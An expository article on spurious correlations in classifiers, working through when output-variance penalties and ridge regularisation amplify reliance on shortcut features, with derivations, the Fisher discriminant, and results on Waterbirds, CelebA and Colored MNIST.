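# When variance-reducing regularisers help against spurious correlations and when they amplify them

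## Shortcuts, distribution shift and the different meanings of variance

A spurious correlation is a link between some property of an input and its label that holds in a classifier's training data but may not hold elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

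Real systems do this. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for a cow on a beach. They also trained a classifier on images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. It misclassified 19% of test images from its training locations and 41% of images from new locations, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20% but did not reduce the ratio between them, so background scenery is probably only part of what the classifier relied on. The problem persists in newer models: *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces some of the objects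 that large vision-language models wrongly report in a picture to backgrounds where those objects usually appear.

An ordinary test does not expose the fault, because test images from the same pool show cows on grass just as often. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Their network learned to classify by position, so it scored well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once position no longer predicted shape. Rules based on shape or on the number of white pixels would have scored just as well on the first test.

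### Terms

A core feature, such as the shape of the animal, has a relation to the label that holds in both training and deployment. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data through a relation that can change. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task, so it cannot be determined from the images alone. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the label were the habitat instead of the kind of bird, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

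Training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label form the majority group (cows on grass, camels on sand), and those in which it disagrees form the minority group. Two labels and two backgrounds give four finer groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four. Distribution shift means any difference between training and deployment data, but here it is mainly a change in how often the shortcut agrees with the label. Environments are data sources that differ in this frequency, such as two countries where 80% and 90% of cow pictures, respectively, show pasture.

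Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It chooses the model f that makes the average loss on the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how bad the prediction f(xᵢ) is when the true label is yᵢ. A regulariser Ω is an extra term that depends on something other than the fit, and training then minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Ω(f).

A regulariser with penalty strength λ amplifies a shortcut if the model relies on the shortcut more, relative to the core feature, than the same model does with λ = 0. Evidence of amplification can come from the model's weights or from a drop in minority-group accuracy.

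### Three datasets

Much of the experimental work uses the same few datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built one of these, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird. In training, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, the smallest group. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that accuracy can be measured on the combinations that are rare in training.

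CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the shortcut. The training set has 162,770 images, of which 1,387 show blond men.

ERM reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1% respectively. The same networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land. They had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that generalises to new ones.

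Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random in a quarter of the images. They coloured each digit red or green to match the resulting label, except in a fraction of images that varied by environment: 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. Predicting from the digit alone is therefore 75% accurate in every environment, while predicting from the colour alone is 80% and 90% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test; the same kind of network on grey images scored 73.0% in the test. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes an "anticausal" variant, in which the label determines the colour, with matching numbers. The label noise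 is 0.25, and the colour associated with label 1 appears on 90%, 80% and 10% of the images with that label in the three environments.

### Why ordinary training picks up the shortcut

On Colored MNIST, label noise makes the digit a worse predictor than the colour, so any method that minimises training error will use the colour. On Waterbirds, ERM also relies on the background, which is harder to explain because the bird determines the label in every image and the background matches the label in only 95% of them.

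The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions of the input. The sharpest result so far concerns an artificial task in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026). LaBonte and Muthukumar train a two-layer network on vectors of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label, y = −x₁x₂, is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two entries, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third entry equals the label except in a small fraction q of examples, and the other entries are noise. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them, whereas x₃ is predictive by itself. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each random batch of examples.

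Early in training, the weights on both features grow geometrically at comparable rates, but the initial push is weaker for the XOR feature by a factor of about √d, so the weights on the shortcut x₃ become much larger. Later, the network's predictions from x₃ are so confident that its loss on the majority group is close to zero, and those examples contribute almost no gradient. The XOR weights need that gradient, so they nearly stop growing. As d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group, with roughly as many training examples as would be enough to learn XOR if x₃ carried no information.

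The theorem requires q to shrink faster than 1/log d, so that the minority group all but vanishes, whereas the minority share in Waterbirds is fixed at 5%. For a fixed q, LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of the early phase still holds, but for the later phase they have only simulations and a calculation for one idealised neuron. In the simulations, with d = 100 and q large enough, some neurons learn XOR after about 500 steps, while others keep the shortcut. The proof is therefore good evidence about which feature the network learns first, but weaker evidence about what it has learned by the end of training on realistic data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar early lead for the shortcut in a linearised network, if the shortcut's signal is strong enough relative to the core feature's.

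In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found that simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more. More reliable shortcuts did too, though reliability made little difference below a threshold and a large difference above it. The experiments varied the difficulty of both features, using functions that included parities, which multiply a chosen number of ±1 entries and get harder to learn as that number rises. The paper also derives the size of the effect. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a proportion p of examples, and part of the network already assigns probability p to the label the shortcut indicates. The gradient on the core feature is then multiplied by 4p(1 − p). This factor is 1 at p = 0.5, so nothing changes, and 0.19 at p = 0.95, the Waterbirds figure.

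A shortcut can slow the learning of the core feature without preventing it. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually fitted the core feature even when the shortcut agreed with it 99% of the time. But they also kept the shortcut, even when the researchers added a regulariser to the loss. On "staircase" functions, whose easy parts help with the harder ones, the networks learned both features at once rather than one after the other.

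A network can also represent a feature that does not affect its predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits an experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined a picture of a 0 or a 1 to a picture of a car or a truck. Both halves predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks' predictions depended only on the digit. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembling did not change this. The later work finds information about the vehicle in the highest-ranked components of such networks. This matters for penalties because some act on what the representation contains and others on how the final classifier weights it. The representation is the vector of hidden-layer values that the network passes to that classifier.

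How easily a network learns a feature depends partly on variance. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) shows that networks first learn the features that explain most of the variance in the input. On Colored MNIST, they learn colour before digit, which is consistent with this finding because the average red and green images differ far more than the average low-digit and high-digit images. In the paper's experiments, adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on colour, although the noise was unrelated to the label. Smaller training batches, which make the updates noisier, reduced the reliance on colour.

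None of this makes simplicity bias an enemy in every case. In the experiments of *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) the shortcut is a single added pixel. While the pixel was faint, SGD did better than Muon, an optimiser that learns features at a more even pace, because the digit was then the dominant feature and SGD concentrated on it. With a brighter pixel the order reversed. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put the trade-off into a formula. They treat a network as if it minimised

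L + N · D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D the extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. If the core rule takes, say, 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut and saves 0.1 bits per example, it wins once N passes 10,000. More data helps in that case. But some unreliable cues are more complicated than the core feature, such as a watermark that reveals which environment an image came from, and there more data eventually makes the cue worth its cost. A pull towards simplicity keeps it out for longer. In their tests on a version of Colored MNIST, the networks switched features along the path that the formula predicts.

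### Five things that variance can mean

Regularisers push a model towards certain solutions, in addition to any tendency it already has. Many of them are said to "reduce variance", but the phrase refers to different quantities that have little in common except how they are calculated.

| Quantity | What varies | What one must know to compute or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the fitted weights | The weights, from one random training sample to another | Inputs and labels |
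| Total variance of the representation | The representation, over all examples | Inputs |
| Within-class variance | The representation, over examples with the same label | Inputs and labels |
| Variance among images of one object | The representation or output, over pictures of the same object | Also which pictures show the same object |
| Variance of loss across environments | The average loss, from one environment to another | Also which environment each example came from |

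Unlike the other variances in the table, the variance of the fitted weights is a property of the training procedure, not of any single trained model. It is the variance in the bias-variance trade-off, and ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, is the classic way to lower it. The total variance of the representation measures spread across examples, and penalising it is related to the information bottleneck, a method that limits how much a representation retains about its input. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) classes REx, at the other end of the table, as a form of invariant learning because it compares a model's loss across environments.

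An identity called the law of total variance ties the total to the within-class part. For a number Z that the network computes and a label Y,

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | Y)] + Var(E[Z | Y]).

The first term on the right is the within-class variance, the variance of Z inside each class averaged over classes. The second is the between-class variance, the variance of the class means.

In a dataset of 100 cows and 100 camels, 90 of the cows are on grass and 90 of the camels are on sand. A pure background detector Z equals +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The mean of Z is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for cows and −0.8 for camels, so the between-class variance is 0.8² = 0.64. The variance within each class is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, which makes the total 1. All of the within-class variance comes from mixing majority and minority examples, since Z is constant among cows on grass and among cows on sand. If 99 of each 100 animals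 were on their usual background, the total would still be 1, but the within-class variance would fall to about 0.04, and by that measure the background would look like an almost perfectly stable property of cows.

Grouping the same images differently gives different answers. If the same cow is photographed on grass and on sand, Z takes the values +1 and −1, so the variance within that pair is 1, however rare cows on sand are in the rest of the data. Variance can also be measured across environments, with the error rate as the loss. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule errs on 20% of images in one training environment and 10% in the other, a variance of 0.0025. The digit rule errs on 25% in both, so its variance is zero even though its average error is higher.

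Regularisers differ in whether they can separate core features from shortcuts, and in what information they use to do so. Penalties on the weights, the total variance or the within-class variance use only inputs and labels, and both kinds of feature predict the label in the training data. If such a penalty does separate them, it must do so through an incidental difference in the features' size or noise, or through the number of minority examples that distinguish them. Other penalties compare images of the same object or losses across environments, which requires extra information about which examples belong together.

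## How a variance penalty chooses between two features: a worked example

A model with one core feature and one shortcut can be solved by hand, and it shows how the effect of a variance penalty depends on the noise in each feature. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result, although several published models are similar.

### The model

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier receives two numbers:

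c = y + Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance v

s = y with probability 0.95, and −y with probability 0.05

Here c is the core feature, such as a noisy measurement of a bird's shape, and s is the shortcut, such as the background. The two are independent given the label y. As in Waterbirds, s matches the label 95% of the time, so its mean in each class is m·y, where m = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and its variance within a class is 1 − m² = 0.19.

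The classifier computes f = a·c + b·s and predicts the sign of f. By symmetry it needs no intercept. Its predictions depend only on the ratio r = b/a, the weight on the shortcut relative to the weight on the core feature. In the majority group the shortcut adds r to the evidence for the right answer, and in the minority group it subtracts r. So

majority accuracy = Φ((1 + r)/√v)

minority accuracy = Φ((1 − r)/√v)

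where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At r = 1 the classifier gets half the minority group right, and above that it gets most of the group wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula of the same shape for the final layer of a network. In it, worst-group error is Φ of a term for the classifier's alignment with the shortcut minus a term for its alignment with the core feature.

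### Without a penalty

Logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf)), is the usual loss for two-class problems. With unlimited data, its average is smallest when f equals the log-odds of the label, meaning the logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1. Because c and s are independent given y, their contributions add. The two Gaussian densities for c give ((c + 1)² − (c − 1)²)/(2v) = 2c/v. The shortcut gives ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 if s = +1 and minus that if s = −1. Therefore

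f = (2/v)·c + 2.944·s

and the ratio is r = (v/2) ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 1.47v.

The shortcut gets a positive weight whenever v is above zero. The best classifier for the training data uses s, because s carries information about the label in that data, so the positive weight is not a failure of training.

### Under a strong penalty

Now add λ times the variance of f to the loss and let λ grow. The outputs shrink towards zero, where the logistic loss is close to a parabola:

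ln(1 + e^(−yf)) ≈ ln 2 − yf/2 + f²/8

The middle term depends on the average of yf, which is a + 0.9b, or half the distance between the two class means of the output. The variance of the output within each class is a²v + 0.19b². For any given distance between the class means, the best classifier is the one with the least variance around them. Minimising a²v + 0.19b² with a + 0.9b held fixed makes a proportional to 1/v and b proportional to 0.9/0.19, so

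r = v·m/(1 − m²) = 0.9v/0.19 ≈ 4.74v.

This limit is the same whether the penalty applies to the total variance or the within-class variance, because the total is the within-class variance plus (a + 0.9b)², which is fixed in this argument.

The result is the Fisher discriminant. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, wanted to tell species of iris apart from four measurements of each flower. As Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, recounts, Fisher looked for the linear combination that maximises the difference between the species' means relative to the standard deviation within species. In modern notation the combination w maximises

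J(w) = (wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₂))² / (wᵀS_W w)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means and S_W is the within-class scatter, a matrix of the features' variances and covariances inside the classes. The solution is proportional to S_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), and Weisstein, in *Fisher's Criterion*, notes that multiplying w by a constant leaves J unchanged. The tutorial *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2019) also writes the aim as a penalised problem: maximise the between-class scatter minus α times the within-class scatter.

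### What happens to the minority group

When v = 0.5, the core feature alone gives 92% accuracy in every group, because Φ(1/√0.5) = 0.921. Without the penalty, r is 0.74, and accuracy is 99.3% in the majority group and about 65% in the minority group. The strong penalty raises r to 2.37, which makes accuracy almost perfect in the majority group but reduces it to about 3% in the minority group.

Average accuracy on the training distribution drops much less, from 97.6% to 95.1%. The shortcut alone would score 95.0%, so the penalised classifier now relies almost entirely on the background. On a test set that splits each class evenly between backgrounds, the unpenalised classifier would score 82%, the penalised one 51% and the core feature alone 92%.

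The penalty does not have to be very strong. Solving the penalised problem numerically for v = 0.5, with the penalty on total variance, gives a minority accuracy of 50% at λ ≈ 0.003 and about 5% at λ = 0.1. Such small values of λ have an effect because the unpenalised outputs have a large variance, about 54.

Other noise levels give these minority-group accuracies:

| Core noise v | Core feature alone | No penalty | Strong penalty |
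|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 94% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 65% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 32% | under 1% |

The thresholds come from setting r = 1, which gives v = 0.19/0.9 ≈ 0.21 with the strong penalty and v = 2/2.944 ≈ 0.68 without it. Below 0.21 the classifier gets most of the minority group right either way, although the penalty still lowers accuracy somewhat. Between 0.21 and 0.68 the penalty makes the classifier go from getting most of the minority group right to getting most of it wrong. Above 0.68 the classifier gets most of the group wrong even without the penalty, and the penalty lowers accuracy further.

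At v = 0 the penalty selects the core feature alone. The output a·c is then constant within each class, so any weight on s adds variance without improving the separation. The penalty can improve on a network trained for a limited time, because gradient descent from zero weights gives the shortcut 0.9 times the core feature's weight in its first step, and that ratio then has to fall to zero. Theorems about the zero-noise case extend this result to penalties on a whole representation.

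Core noise v describes the feature as the network measures it, and a network may measure the shape of a bird poorly. Waterbirds can therefore have v above 0 even though the bird determines the label in every image. If the whole minority group stands in for the worst group, the unpenalised model reproduces the accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds (97.3% on average, 60.0% in the worst group) at v ≈ 0.55. One matched pair of figures is weak evidence that networks behave like this model, but it does suggest that core noise between the thresholds is realistic.

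### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

The shortcut's rare failures account for most of its within-class variance. A minority example lies 1.9 from its class mean of 0.9 or −0.9, while a majority example lies only 0.1 away. Minority examples make up 5% of the data, so they contribute 0.05 × 1.9² ≈ 0.18 of the within-class variance of 0.19. The variance penalty does count these failures, but there are so few of them that the shortcut still has lower variance than the other feature.

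Dividing the squared class mean by the within-class variance gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.81/0.19 ≈ 4.3 for the shortcut and 1/v for the core feature. The shortcut has the better ratio once v exceeds 0.235, but it is more accurate on its own only once v exceeds 0.37. Between those values, the penalty gives the shortcut more influence, although the core feature is more accurate even on the training distribution.

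In this model the penalty amplifies the shortcut whenever its reliability is above one half and v is above zero. The ratio is v(m + m³/3 + m⁵/5 + …) without the penalty and v(m + m³ + m⁵ + …) with it, so every term after the first is larger with the penalty. The penalty multiplies the ratio by 1.2 if the shortcut agrees with the label 75% of the time, by 2.0 at 90%, by 3.2 at 95% and by 10.8 at 99%. It therefore gives the largest boost to the most reliable shortcuts, which have the fewest examples to reveal their failures.

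The amplification depends on the shape of the shortcut's noise. If s were y plus Gaussian noise, like the core feature, then for any given distance between the class means, reducing the variance of f would lower both the logistic loss and the penalty. The same direction would be best at every λ, and the penalty would only shrink the weights. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) models the shortcut as Gaussian around a value set by the background, not by the label. Within each group, the best linear classifier follows the difference between the class means, a standard result in discriminant analysis, and the shortcut's part of that difference has opposite signs in the majority and minority groups. A variance penalty would not rotate either group's classifier, but it can rotate a single classifier for the mixed data, because the shortcut's distribution within a class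 then has two separate peaks.

### Published theory on core and shortcut noise

The dependence on relative noise also appears in models without any penalty. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, study regression with a two-layer linear network. The label is a function of the core features plus noise of variance η²_core, and in training the shortcut is the label plus noise of variance η²_spu. In deployment the shortcut is pure noise. They prove that the training loss is smallest when the core features receive a share

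η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

of the weight and the shortcut receives the rest. The ratio of shortcut weight to core weight is then η²_core/η²_spu, the noise of one feature over the noise of the other. The Fisher ratio of 0.9v/0.19 has the same form.

Their experiments vary the noise directly. One dataset, Dominoes, places a photograph of an object above a handwritten digit. The object is the core feature, the digit is the shortcut, and the researchers mislabel a chosen fraction of each. They fine-tune a pretrained network by ERM, retrain its last layer on data where the digit is uninformative, and compare the result with the original pretrained features. When the core feature had less noise than the shortcut, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 6.7 points. As the core noise rose or the shortcut noise fell, the gain shrank and then became a loss of 12 points. On Waterbirds, where the background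 disagrees with the label in 5% of training images, fine-tuning improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when the bird labels were clean. It became harmful once 6% of the bird labels were wrong, and at 10% it reduced worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points. Because the last layer was retrained in each case, these results reflect what the representation retains. In both datasets, fine-tuning began to hurt near the point where the two noise levels were equal.

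Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, let the shortcut reverse its sign in a proportion 1 − p of examples. They give its weight under squared loss as

(2p − 1)η²_core / (η²_core + η²_spu).

This is exact at p = 1. For smaller p, direct minimisation adds another term to the denominator, (1 − (2p − 1)²) times the variance of the core signal, because the reversals add noise to the shortcut. The paper's formula therefore overstates the shortcut's weight somewhat. The paper also includes a simulation close to the worked example, but without the penalty. It trains logistic regression on a core feature with noise variance 0.6, a noisy two-valued shortcut and a pure noise feature. The model reached 95.4% average accuracy on the training data and 66.2% in the worst group.

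A third model, from the simulations in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), uses many coordinates for each of the worked example's two features. Each input has 100 core coordinates with noise variance 100 and 100 shortcut coordinates with noise variance 1. Averaging each set gives a core feature with v = 1 and an almost noiseless two-valued shortcut that agrees with the label in 90% of examples. For these values, the formulas above give a minority accuracy of 46% without a penalty and 11% with a strong one.

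Sagawa and colleagues gave every group equal total weight in the loss. This is equivalent to making the shortcut 50% reliable, so with unlimited data the model would give the shortcut zero weight. With 3,000 examples, a model too small to fit them all had a worst-group error of 28.5%, but for very large models this error levelled off at around 55%. The large models could memorise the minority examples individually and use the shortcut for everything else. The worked example assumes unlimited data and two weights, so it cannot show this memorisation.

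### Squared loss

Under squared loss, the variance penalty shrinks a linear classifier without rotating it. The average of (y − f)² is

1 − 2(a + 0.9b) + E[f²]

and since f has mean zero, λ times its variance is λE[f²]. The penalty only multiplies the last term by 1 + λ, and the solution is the unpenalised one divided by 1 + λ. At v = 0.5 the unpenalised weights are 0.275 on the core feature and 0.652 on the shortcut. Setting λ = 1 halves both, and every prediction keeps its sign. A penalty on within-class variance shrinks the weights by a different factor but also leaves their ratio alone.

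This does not make squared loss safe, because its ratio is 4.74v from the start. At v = 0.5, minority accuracy is about 3% even without a penalty. *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements* (Fisher, 1938) shows why. Regressing a numerical code for the class on the measurements gives the coefficients of the discriminant, up to a constant factor. Squared loss contains the term E[f²], so in effect it already includes an output-variance penalty. Logistic loss approaches the same classifier only when a penalty is added. The penalty therefore amplifies the shortcut under logistic loss but not under squared loss, although the two classifiers end up equally bad.

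The exception also holds only if the classes are equal in size or the threshold is chosen separately. Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, shows that class proportions affect the intercept of a least-squares classifier but not the direction of its weights. The intercept equals the difference in class shares minus the weighted mean of the inputs. If a penalty shrinks the weights but leaves the intercept unpenalised, the difference in class shares dominates the classifier's output. With 70% of examples in one class, a strong enough penalty makes the classifier predict that class for every input.

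### Networks that are not linear in the features

The rotation under logistic loss also depends on the classifier being linear. Suppose f could be any function of c and s, with the penalty on its total variance. For an input whose label is +1 with probability η, the expected logistic loss has slope 1/2 − η at f = 0, and the penalty λf² has slope zero there, so the best output has the same sign as the log-odds for every λ. The penalty lowers the classifier's confidence without changing its decisions, and the minority accuracy at v = 0.5 stays at 65%. A linear classifier can shrink its largest outputs only by changing its weights, which also affects its other outputs. The worked example therefore applies most directly to a final layer trained on fixed features.

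In a network that is still learning its features, a penalty on the output can even help. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes "spectral decoupling", which adds (λ/2)f² to the logistic loss for each training example. In the worked example, where f has mean zero, this is the same as penalising total output variance. On Colored MNIST, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The penalised network had still learned the colour. On blank coloured images, it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4%, as a rule based only on colour would. But the penalised network was less confident about colour, so evidence from the digit could outweigh it when both were present.

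The proposed explanation is that the penalty limits the network's confidence on the majority examples, so those examples keep supplying the gradient the network needs to learn the digit. This does not happen in the worked example, because both features are available from the start and training continues to the optimum.

The size of the gain on Colored MNIST should be treated with caution because the researchers state that they tuned all the methods they compared on the test environment. A classifier that used only colour would be right on 85% of the pooled training images, whereas the penalised network was right on 70.0%. The chosen settings therefore made the network fit the training data less well than it could have, and without the test environment the researchers would have had little reason to choose them.

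On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2% while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. That experiment used a different version of the penalty, which pulls the outputs towards a target value and sets the target and strength separately for each class. Some of the improvement may therefore come from treating the classes differently rather than from reducing variance.

### Evading the penalty by rescaling

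Many regularisers act on a hidden layer instead of the output. Take a network with a single hidden unit h and output f = u·h. Dividing the incoming weights of h by 10 and multiplying u by 10 leaves every output unchanged but divides the variance of h by 100. Repeating this makes the penalty as small as one likes without changing the fit. The two-layer network in *Freeze then Train* can be rescaled in the same way, since its output x·W·b depends only on the product of the feature weights W and the final weights b. A penalty on the hidden layer alone therefore doesn't change which classifier is optimal, although it can still affect a network whose training is stopped early.

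Fixing the size of u closes this route, because the variance of h is then the variance of f divided by a constant. An ordinary penalty κu² on the final weight also works, but it changes the form of the regulariser. For a given output, the network can choose u to minimise

λ Var(f)/u² + κu²

and the minimum is 2√(λκ) times the standard deviation of f. The two penalties together thus act as one penalty on the output's standard deviation, with a strength that depends on both λ and κ. Unlike the variance penalty, this one sets the output to exactly zero at a finite strength, which at v = 0.5 is 2√(λκ) ≈ 0.46. Just below that point, the only direction still worth using is the one with the largest class separation per unit of standard deviation. That is again the Fisher discriminant, with its ratio of 4.74v.

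## Weight penalties and reliance on the shortcut

Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights. Weight decay, its counterpart in neural networks, shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each training step, which is equivalent to the same penalty under plain gradient descent. Both methods reduce the variance of the fitted weights but also bias them, and if a core feature and a shortcut are correlated, part of that bias affects the shortcut's weight.

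### Where the bias goes

Suppose a core feature c and a shortcut s each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the label is c plus unrelated noise. For instance, c = ±1 could be the kind of animal and s = ±1 the background, which agree in 95% of examples. With unlimited data, least squares finds the right weights, 1 on c and 0 on s.

With limited data, the weight estimates are noisy, mostly along c − s, the direction in which the two features disagree. When both directions are scaled to unit length, the inputs have a variance of only 0.1 along c − s, compared with 1.9 along c + s, where the features agree. The sampling variance of a least-squares weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its input, so the weight along c − s has 19 times the sampling variance of the weight along c + s. In the animal example, only the minority group provides any information about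 c − s.

Ridge multiplies the weight along each direction by V/(V + t), where V is the variance of that direction and t is the effective strength of the penalty. The correct weights (1, 0) are the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which lies along c + s, and (0.5, −0.5), which lies along c − s. At t = 0.1, ridge keeps 95% of the first part and 50% of the second, which gives

0.95 · (0.5, 0.5) + 0.50 · (0.5, −0.5) = (0.725, 0.225).

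The sampling variance along c − s falls by three quarters, but the shortcut now has a weight of 0.225. On data like the training data, this bias adds only 0.015 to the squared error, because s nearly always agrees with c. If c and s were independent, the same bias would add 0.126.

On this kind of data, an output-variance penalty has the opposite effect to ridge. In the worked example with a noise-free core feature, it selected the core feature alone. Ridge penalises the squared weights, so it favours splitting weight across features. Two weights of 0.5 incur half the penalty of a single weight of 1.

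### Measuring the shortcut's influence

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse this effect for inputs with d core coordinates and d shortcut coordinates. The label is a linear function of the core coordinates plus noise. Their measure of reliance starts from an image such as a boat on blue water and replaces the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck. If the model's output still correlates with the original label, the background must be responsible. Formally,

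C = Cov(f(c̃, s), y)

where s and the label y come from the same example and c̃ is a core feature drawn independently. A large C guarantees errors once the background stops being informative. If the outputs and the noise-free labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on such data is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²).

Without a penalty, C is zero on average over the label noise, as long as the data determine the weights uniquely. The least-squares weights equal the true weights, which are zero on the shortcut, plus an error that depends on the label noise and averages to zero. With a ridge penalty of strength λ, and with n and d both large, C is close to

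C(λ) = θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ*

where θ* holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and P keeps the shortcut coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The effective strength τ is the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ).

τ is always larger than λ, and the gap grows as the number of examples per coordinate falls. In the two-variable case, t takes the place of τ. The weights are (0.19 + t)/D on the core variable and 0.9t/D on the shortcut, where D = (1 + t)² − 0.81, and C is 0.9 times the shortcut's weight.

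| Effective strength t | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut ÷ core | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

C peaks at t = √0.19 ≈ 0.44 and then falls, because a strong penalty shrinks every output towards zero. But the ratio of the two weights, 0.9t/(0.19 + t), determines a classifier's decisions, and it keeps rising towards 0.9. A low C under a strong penalty therefore does not mean the classifier has become more robust.

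Bombari and Mondelli also prove three upper limits on C. It cannot exceed the largest singular value of the covariance between core and shortcut coordinates, so a shortcut uncorrelated with the core feature does no harm. It cannot exceed the square of Σ's largest eigenvalue divided by τ, which is the shrinking of outputs seen in the table. For weak penalties the useful limit is

τ · √(Var(y) − σ²) · (L − S)/(S√K).

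Here σ² is the variance of the label noise and K is the smallest eigenvalue of the core feature's covariance. S is the smallest eigenvalue of the shortcut's remaining covariance once the core feature is known, so it is small when the two are nearly interchangeable. L is the largest eigenvalue of the shortcut's own covariance. It is large when a few directions dominate, as in a uniform background, and Bombari and Mondelli define a simple shortcut as one with a large L. In the two-variable case this limit is 4.3τ, which matches the initial slope of C exactly.

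### The best test error comes with a rising C

Practitioners usually choose the penalty strength λ by test error on data that resemble the training data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this choice favours the shortcut. With more examples than coordinates, the test loss falls as λ rises from zero and eventually rises again. If the core coordinates are uncorrelated with unit variance, reliance on the shortcut, C, is never negative and increases with λ up to some value. With enough data, the test loss reaches its minimum at a smaller λ than that, where C is positive and still increasing.

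The theorem's "enough data" condition is demanding when the correlation is strong. If each core coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 with its own shortcut coordinate and the label noise has variance 1, the theorem requires about 4,200 examples per coordinate, and MNIST has about 30. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the two-variable case, if the sample covariance equals the true one, the best strength is t = 2σ²/n. With σ² = 1 and 20 examples, the best strength is 0.1, which is the second row of the table. C is still rising at that strength, and it would still be rising at the best strength for as few as five examples. The best penalty and the bias both shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

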